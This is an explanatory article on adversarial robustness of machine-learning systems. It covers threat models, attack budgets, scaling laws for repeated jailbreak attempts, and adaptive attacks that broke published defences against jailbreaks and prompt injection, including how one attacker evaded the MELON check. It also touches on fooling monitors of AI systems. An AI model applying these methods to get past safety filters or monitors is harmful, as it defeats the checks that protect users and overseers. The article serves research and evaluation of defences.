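# Reliable AI Decisions Against Well-Resourced Adversaries and Novel Attacks

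## What the goal asks for

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to make correct decisions even when someone has designed its inputs to cause mistakes. Spammers have been writing emails to fool filters for decades. The research field grew large after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. The same concern now applies to malware detectors, chatbots, and AI systems that read email and operate browsers for their users.

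*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide to research on existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. An appendix describes an ideal for each of several research areas. In the ideal for this area, "an adversarially robust system would make reliable decisions given adversarially constructed inputs". The system would also withstand adversaries who have large budgets and use unexpected attacks, and detect adversarial inputs and behaviour.

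The goal has five requirements, and a system could meet some but not others. Reliability comes in degrees. Hendrycks and Mazeika count it in "nines": a system that succeeds with probability $p$ has $k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$ nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. They argue that no real-world system is totally reliable, partly because of adversaries. An attacker with a large budget can keep trying after a thousand failures, and success tends to grow with spending. An unexpected attack is one the defender neither trained on nor tested against, so years of hardening against known attacks may help little. Detecting an adversarial input is a different task from deciding on it correctly, since a detector can flag a doctored image without identifying the right label. The appendix does not define adversarial behaviour, but the term plausibly covers a user's pattern of requests, each harmless on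 its own, as well as the conduct of an AI system that works against its overseers.

### Two motives

Robustness also matters when there is no human attacker. Developers may train an AI system to earn high scores from a proxy objective, a second model that stands in for human values. Training then searches for whatever scores well, and it can end up exploiting the proxy's weak spots. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already called adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika reason that if gaming the proxy becomes hard enough, the only practical way to score well will be to behave as the proxy is supposed to reward. They conclude that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimise. This holds only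 if "robust" also means that the proxy's scores are right across the whole range of situations the optimiser can reach, because a proxy with stable but mistaken scores would resist every attack and still be a bad thing to maximise.

The other reason is that people and automated systems will monitor AI systems for destructive behaviour, and a monitor that an adversary can fool gives little protection. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of detectors for network intruders and malware, which fail once attackers learn to change their behaviour to avoid detection.

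### Why visible changes count

Most research on image classifiers limited the attacker to small changes, usually by capping the change to any pixel. Hendrycks and Mazeika drop the cap because they are concerned with optimisers that cause mistakes of any kind, and these need not stay within it. The attack may be plainly visible or of a type nobody foresaw, and there may be no person to notice that an input looks odd. The 2021 paper had made a similar argument from present-day cases. A malware author needs only a program that the detector misses, whether or not it resembles a harmless one, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image.

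Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are allowed to submit, then searched for a real case of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change to a given input that no person could notice | None that they found compelling |
| Any change to a given input that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems genuine to a person | An innocent-sounding voicemail that triggers a command on a home voice assistant |
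| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam that still delivers its advertisement, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

They were also unconvinced by the field's favourite example, a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

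The small-change rule is still useful because it lets researchers measure and compare robustness. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that robustness to small changes does not carry over to realistic threats. But they think a system that fails this limited test will almost certainly fail against realistic threats too.

### Adversarial inputs in symbols

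An adversarial input is an input that somebody has built, usually by search or optimisation, to make a model decide wrongly. Take a model $f$, an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, and a set $C(x)$ of inputs that the attacker may submit in its place. The attacker looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x' \in C(x)} L\big(f(x'), y\big)$$

where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. Under the small-change rule, $C(x)$ holds every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some amount $\epsilon$. For the malware author it holds every program that still does its damage. The 2022 goal leaves $C(x)$ open.

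Finding the exact maximum damage usually takes more computing power than anyone has. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats an attack as a lower bound on the possible damage. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still decides correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. It is an optimistic figure for the same reason, since a better attack can only lower it.

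The simplest model in which tiny changes do great harm is a linear one, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked it out. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values (three per pixel), here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker moves every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Every one of these moves pushes the score the same way, and the total is

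$$\epsilon \, m \, n = \tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

with $m$ the average weight size and $n$ the number of values. If the score feeds a logistic function, which turns scores into probabilities, a push of 5.9 in the other direction takes a classifier from 95% confidence in "cat" to about 5%. No single pixel value has moved by more than one step.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the pushes mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.01 and each value moves up or down with equal probability, the score typically shifts by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. Testing a classifier on noisy images is therefore a poor way to predict how it will perform against a search. The effect of deliberate changes also grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each pixel stays the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the calculation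 to a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changes of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%, although a person could still read the digits.

They went on to suggest that deep neural networks fail for the same reason, because they are too close to linear. Later measurements suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at creases, and if near-linearity fully explained the failures, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, with more creases along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The arithmetic still shows how imperceptible changes can add up, but deep networks must also have weaknesses beyond near-linearity.

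### Threat models, budgets and adaptive attackers

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. The boxing pirate wants the stream to stay up, knows only whether the platform has taken it down, can crop and re-film the footage, and has one evening. Carlini and colleagues divide threat models into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses much the same categories in its official terminology. Researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who have the model's full details, from black-box attackers, who can at most send inputs and see the results. Security engineers prefer to assume a white-box attacker wherever they can, because they hold that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

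An attack success rate means little without a threat model. The rate is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets compromised after a stated number of attempts. A 5% rate indicates a far weaker system if each attacker gets one attempt than if each gets ten thousand. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, warns against comparing rates across threat models.

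The attack budget is the limit on what an attacker may do or use, and it can be measured in several ways. Image researchers often limit the size of the change, for instance to at most 8/255 per pixel value. Other budgets limit the number of attempts (a hundred prompts to a chatbot), computation (a day of automated search on one graphics processor), or money and expert time (a month's work by a hired specialist). There is no simple way to convert between these measures. For example, a defence that withstands a million automated attempts may still fail against one patient expert.

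An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Some defences, for example, scramble the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the loss and guides many attacks. Standard attacks then fail and the defence looks strong, but the vulnerable inputs remain. An attacker who understands how the defence works can send in many inputs and rebuild a usable gradient from the labels that come back. Carlini and colleagues see very limited value in an evaluation that uses only ready-made attacks.

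It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a considerable advantage if the attacker has to commit to a method first, because the defender can then collect samples of the method's output and train on them. Defenders don't have that advantage under the 2022 goal, which requires a system to withstand novel attacks, meaning kinds of attack its defenders neither trained on nor tested against. The system therefore has to be ready before the attacker moves.

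### Average case and worst case

Ordinary testing measures how often a system fails on inputs drawn from everyday use. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so the tester could hardly tell this system from one that never fails. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, it has nine nines of reliability.

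Attackers choose their inputs. If an attacker can find a failing input by search and submit it repeatedly, the system's reliability against that attacker may be zero nines. Average-case reliability therefore depends on the system and the stream of inputs it receives, while worst-case robustness depends on the system and the set of inputs an attacker can reach. High average-case reliability is no evidence of worst-case robustness, but if a capable adversary tries hard to cause a failure and cannot, accidents of the same kind are unlikely too.

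### From image classifiers to language models

General-purpose language models brought new kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a play. In a prompt injection, an outsider diverts the model from its task by planting instructions in material it reads, such as a line on a web page telling it to forward the user's email. The victim is normally the user. The danger is greatest for an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser views web pages, clicks and types in the user's browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that the agent's usefulness makes it a more valuable target.

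Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a decade of work had left even the toy problem of small pixel changes largely unsolved, and that the move to language models had brought problems that were harder to define, solve and evaluate. They published a version at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

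Success is harder to define for attacks on chatbots than for attacks on image classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but "harmful" text has no formal definition and people disagree about what it includes. The set $C(x)$ of inputs an attacker may use also no longer has clear limits. A cap on pixel changes made sense for images because the right answer depended on the image, and replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. A chatbot should never produce certain answers, whatever the input, so any text may qualify as an attack. Under some threat models, the attacker can even retrain the model. Yet "anything that yields harmful text" is too broad a definition, since a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage has not found a new weakness.

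Solving the problem requires strong attacks to train and test against, and these are harder to build for text than for images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly, and the gradient shows which way to change it. Text is made of discrete units, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. In 2025, skilled people still found worse failures than automated methods did. Schwinn and colleagues noted that year that automated attacks on language models often failed even when the model had no defence, which deprived evaluators of a useful check. With image classifiers, evaluators could remove every limit on the attacker, and if the attack still failed, they knew something was wrong with the test.

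In evaluations, researchers commonly ask a language model to judge whether another model's answer is harmful. These judges make mistakes, and attackers can fool them. A defence whose filter resembles the judge may get a near-perfect score because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so evaluators must also measure helpfulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies also update their models without notice, so outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on the same system.

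The claim about automated search has become outdated fastest. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures. On a set of prompt-injection scenarios, the model did substantially better than the human red-teamers who had written the original attacks, though its developers caution that this does not make it better than people in every setting. Prompt injection may be easier to automate than attacks meant to elicit harmful output, because a program can check whether an email was sent, and an attacking model can learn from that signal, while harmfulness has no equally clear test.

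Rando and colleagues also respond to objections to their pessimism. Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the developer only has to block certain outputs rather than get every label right. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers. Others say the problems look harder because the field has moved from toy problems to real security, which is what it should be studying. That may well be true, but it does not help anyone measure progress. The best-supported objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues agree that this is true on average, but they see barely any improvement in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful output under attack.

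Events in 2026 support the distinction, though not all of the pessimism. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and that its previous models were highly vulnerable to the new automated attacker. A high score on a fixed set of attacks had evidently become a poor predictor of what a stronger attacker could do.

Both papers recommend that scientific work return to smaller, precisely defined problems, like the earlier problem of capped pixel changes. Listing the permitted attacks precisely gives researchers numbers they can compare, but it excludes the unexpected attacks that Hendrycks and Mazeika included in the goal.

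## How success grows with the attacker's budget

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. Suppose each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and at least one succeeds with probability

$$S(n) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, a thousand attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of success, and three thousand give 95%. In general, the attacker needs about $0.7/p$ attempts for an even chance and about $3/p$ for a 95% chance. A defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to work therefore forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This may stop someone who types each attempt by hand, but a script can make the extra attempts with little delay.

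The formula treats all targets as equally vulnerable, but some are much harder than others. A target may be a harmful request the attacker wants a chatbot to answer, or a task the attacker wants a hijacked agent to carry out. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success against 10% of targets and a one-in-a-million chance against the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but success grows very differently with the number of attempts.

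| Attempts per target | Targets broken if all have a rate of 0.1% | Targets broken if 10% have a rate of 1% and the rest one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 67% |

In the mixed case, a thousand attempts break nearly all the weak targets and almost none of the strong ones. For a given average success rate, repeated attempts break the most targets when all of them are equally vulnerable, so differences between targets always reduce the number broken. The average success rate on single attempts is therefore a poor basis for forecasting how many targets repeated attempts will break. A levelling-off in success can also mislead a tester, who might stop at a thousand attempts and conclude that 90% of the targets were safe, though most of those would fall to an attacker who made a million.

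Real tests show the same effect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tried to hijack an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the more resistant models of its day. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported results for five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder for the attacker than others. The average also gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom, so CAISI recommends looking at each task separately.

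The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a count of attempts means little unless the attempts differ, either because the attacker varies the prompt at random or because the model or its defence responds at random. Sending the same prompt a thousand times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure also breaks the assumption, but does better than the formula predicts.

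### The dispute over the curve

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how the success rate of a simple random attack grows with the number of attempts. The researchers took 159 harmful requests, altered letters and capitals at random, and kept sending new variants of each until the model complied or they had tried 10,000. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 41% after 100 variants and 78% after 10,000. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, it reached 89% after 10,000. The successful prompts were not especially effective in themselves, working only about a fifth of the time when sent again.

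Those models are long out of date, but the curve has shaped the later research. For many models, the success rate $S$ after $N$ attempts roughly followed

$$-\log S = aN^{-b}$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. Once $S$ is close to 1, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of targets still holding out. That share then falls as a power of $N$, which means that every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by the same factor. The law was useful for forecasting. From 1,000 text attempts, Hughes and colleagues could predict the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

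A power law comes from mixing targets of different strengths, even though the chance that any single target holds out shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If $p$ is the attacker's chance of breaking a given target on each attempt, the share of targets that survive $n$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all targets. By then, nearly all targets with $p$ well above $1/n$ have fallen, and nearly all those with $p$ well below it have survived. At large $n$, the curve therefore depends on how many targets have $p$ very close to zero, and three papers from 2026 make different assumptions about that.

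Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives, for large $N$,

$$1 - S(N) \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

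where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The exponent $\alpha$ is small when many targets are extremely resistant. If 20% of targets survive 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.5, about 6% will survive 1,000, and it will take 40,000 to bring the figure down to 1%.

One test of the method used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes each request's observed success rate will hold, was off by 12.04 points because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

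The same experiments show that which attack is more dangerous can depend on the attacker's budget. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial text succeeded more often than random changes to letters when each had one attempt per request. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt per request would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order for an attacker who can make many.

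Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the power law can give way to something faster. They add an exponential factor, so that after $k$ attempts

$$1 - S(k) \approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

If some targets are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the power law remains. If the attack is strong enough to give even the safest target some minimum chance of failing, $\mu$ is nonzero, the exponential takes over and the remaining targets fail quickly. Adding an optimised string of text to harmful requests produced this exponential pattern in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Results for a stronger target model stayed close to the power law.

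*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes both accounts. Its model borrows from the physics of glass, where particles escape from traps of varying depth, and implies that success rates are roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely resistant targets than a beta distribution. The share of targets that survive therefore falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale, and no single exponent fits. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

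Biroli attributes the exponential to the size of the test set. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve depends only on that request. The curve for a single request is always exponential. When Biroli drew smaller subsets from his 400 requests, the exponential appeared earlier, as expected if this explanation is correct.

His forecasts were also better. Using data from up to 100 variants per request, he predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 variants. His predictions for two models were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta method. Errors in the earlier papers also give him some support. Nine of the twelve forecasts by Feng and colleagues were below the true success rate, and those of Hughes and colleagues were consistently too low for the models that ended up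 most thoroughly broken. Both errors would be expected if the most resistant targets are rarer than a power law implies. If so, a developer who extrapolates a power law from a small test will underestimate how often a patient attacker succeeds.

The evidence is narrow. Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker cannot do to a commercial model. For one model, a human check found that only 14% of the answers flagged by his main automated judge were harmful, although the forecasts remained accurate with a stricter judge. His explanation of the exponential has not been tested on the optimised strings that Halder and colleagues used, so both effects may be real. All these curves also describe an attacker who keeps drawing attempts from the same distribution, but a capable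 attacker would change that distribution.

### Attackers who adapt

In CAISI's tests, the strongest attack already in the test suite hijacked the Claude agent in 11% of cases. CAISI staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to create attacks for this model, developing them on one set of user tasks and testing them on another. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. It also worked in three simulated settings it wasn't designed for, so an attacker may not need to know much about where an agent is deployed.

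*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and companies, is the broadest study of adaptive attacks on language models. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The attackers used four methods, all of which repeated the same steps: propose some text, see how the defended system responds, then keep the best attempts and revise them.

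The team found gradient-based attacks unreliable for text and used them on only one defence. The reinforcement-learning attack scored text proposed by a language model and trained the model to propose higher-scoring text. The search attack gave a language model some earlier attempts with feedback on each and asked it for better ones, using up to 800 queries. The fourth method was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

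| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a second model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
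| Runs a hidden check | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker get around it, as happened with MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON raises an alarm, because the user's request can't have caused them. An attacker who had read the paper soon found wording that took effect only in the first run.

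The underlying model also mattered. The results for the filters come from agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise those figures, but they did not test this. Their attackers had advantages that an outsider may lack, including access to the filters' confidence scores. The researchers wanted to find out whether the defences could be broken, and their study provides less evidence about the budget a real attacker would need.

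At least one human participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people, because it sets the combined efforts of up to several hundred of them against a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Automated attackers have also improved since then, as OpenAI's GPT-Red shows.

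The competition shows how a low success rate per attempt can make a defence look stronger than it is. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model, but there were so many submissions that 69 got through.

A larger competition in 2026 produced the same pattern. According to Dziemian (2026), of the security company Gray Swan, which hosted it, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was hijacked at least once, some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the reverse. An attacker can therefore spend most of the budget on one resistant model and reuse the successful attacks on weaker ones.

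### Why fixed test sets misled

Developers had tested the 12 defences, usually on collections of attack prompts from earlier papers. Those prompts had worked on older models. Developers know what the collections contain and may train on them or tune a defence until the attacks stop working, so a low attack success rate may show only that the defence recognises familiar wording. In most of machine learning, a system that has partly memorised its test is still somewhat useful on similar cases, but in security the attacker will look for cases that differ from the test.

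On GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the fixed attacks in a widely used test suite succeeded 0% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A useless defence added to that model would therefore have received a perfect score against the fixed attacks.

Some of the developers had gone further and run automated attacks, but they usually took a general-purpose method from another paper, gave it a modest amount of computation and did not adapt it to their defence. Nasr and colleagues think the field picked up this habit from research on image classifiers, where standard attack algorithms are far more reliable than on text.

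A stronger attacker can also make the scoring less reliable. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times. This raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. The team checked successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases. They suggest that developers first spend some time trying to break their own defence, since developers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

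### Robustness in dollars

If a determined attacker usually gets through, it is more useful to ask what the attack costs. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a public leaderboard in July 2026 to estimate this. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the price of a universal jailbreak, defined as a reusable method that gets a model to comply with at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains are chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber, with 72 requests in each.

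The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 more requests, then ran the full set only on those that passed again.

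| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,200 |

The two lower prices are the team's spending on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success, counting near-identical jailbreaks only partly as separate finds. Depending on the domain, that cost is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The exception is biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The ranking stays the same even though the prices change with the method.

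FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result when it says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The technical report counts a jailbreak that works in any one domain, and it reports none for Grok 4.5 in biology, even with the expert's combinations.

The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They also depend on the attacker's skill. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Most importantly, the prices leave out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, the kind that broke most of the 12 defences. Timm and colleagues excluded these attacks as too expensive to run at this scale, but noted that they can be especially effective against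 the best-defended models. They describe their standard as a minimum, and the announcement warns that a model with no universal jailbreak on the leaderboard "is not certified secure".

Even so, small flaws in the scoring are unlikely to explain a more than hundredfold difference between models under nearly the same test. The difference shows that some developers have made simple attacks take much more effort. It also shows a limit on what one careful developer can achieve, since an attacker who wants dangerous information can go to the least protected model that has it.

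Other testers count expert time instead of money. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute still broke every system it tested. Seven hours will put off a casual user, but it is little time for an organised group, especially if the group can reuse the jailbreak.

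### What a clean test shows

Suppose that a tester makes $n$ independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find out how high it could plausibly be, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if all 300 attempts fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below about 1%.

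A test that finds no successful attacks gives little assurance against an attacker with a larger budget than the tester's. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a test of 300 attempts will find no successes 74% of the time, but an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester's budget therefore has to grow with the attacker's. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million attempts without a success.

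The bound also applies to the average over the targets tested. If each of the 300 attempts used a different request, the result is compatible with a model that always complies with 1% of requests, and an attacker who finds one of these will succeed on the first attempt.

FAR.AI used the rule of three to estimate its $14,200 figure. None of the 1,000 random combinations it tested was a universal jailbreak, so the share that work is probably below 0.3%. The team then calculated what an attacker would have to spend to find one if they were that rare. The figure is a lower bound, and the true cost could be unlimited if no such jailbreak exists. But 0.3% of more than 100 million combinations is over 300,000, so many working attacks could still exist.

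Scoring errors further weaken a clean result. People who checked a sample of FAR.AI's results found that the automated judges had missed 24% of the successful attacks. At that rate, a method that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The sample contained no successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, so the judges' miss rate on those models is unknown.

More attempts and better scoring can reduce all these errors, but they cannot correct for the choice of attacks. The 1% bound from the 300 attempts holds only for attacks drawn in the same way, not for methods that the tester left out or that nobody had yet invented. If CAISI had used only the attacks it already had, it would have put the Claude agent's failure rate at 11%, and it would not have found the attack that succeeded in 81% of cases, however many times it repeated them.

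## What mathematics guarantees and rules out

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every attack within a stated limit, including those nobody has invented yet. A certificate, for example, proves that no attack within that limit can change one particular decision. Some theorems show that no classifier can be robust under certain conditions, or that robustness takes more data or a larger model.

### Why errors lie close to most inputs

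In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) devised a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Every input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which one. After training on 50 million points, a neural network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. Yet a search that started from random points on the inner sphere, and never left that sphere, found mistakes at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

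An odd property of high-dimensional spheres explains this. A point on a sphere of radius 1 has $n$ coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Whichever direction is called north, nearly all of the surface lies within a few multiples of 0.045 of the equator.

Now suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong. These errors would be farthest from everything else if they formed a single round cap at the north pole, because an isoperimetric inequality (a theorem about which shapes have the least surroundings) shows that no other shape of the same area does better. But each coordinate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the middle. To hold 1% of the surface, the cap must therefore stretch from the pole down to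 a height of $2.33/\sqrt{n}$. In 500 dimensions that is 0.10 above the equator, right next to where most points are. The greatest average distance to an error is roughly

$$d_{\max} \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33. Doubling the distance takes 4.65 standard deviations, which means cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

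Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs and found that the nearest error to a typical point was about as far away as the theorem allows. On this task, a classifier can become much more robust only by making far fewer mistakes. The theorem does not limit a classifier that makes no errors, and one of the three designs learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points. When trained on one million, it still made errors, but they were too rare for random testing to find.

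Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to classifiers that make no ordinary mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels at most half of the sphere "cat". Other labels cover at least half, and in many dimensions nearly every point on a sphere is close to any given half of it. The chance that a random cat is already misclassified, or lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of another label, is at least

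$$1 - V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

where $V$ is the density of cats where they are most crowded, compared with an even spread over the whole sphere. If cats fill half the sphere evenly, $V$ is 2. With 500 dimensions and an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, only about 6 cats in 100,000 are then safe. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for the cube that contains every image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

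### Whether real images fit the assumptions

If cats occupy only a tiny region, $V$ is enormous and the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Photographs probably do occupy a tiny region, since random pixel values almost never look like a cat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

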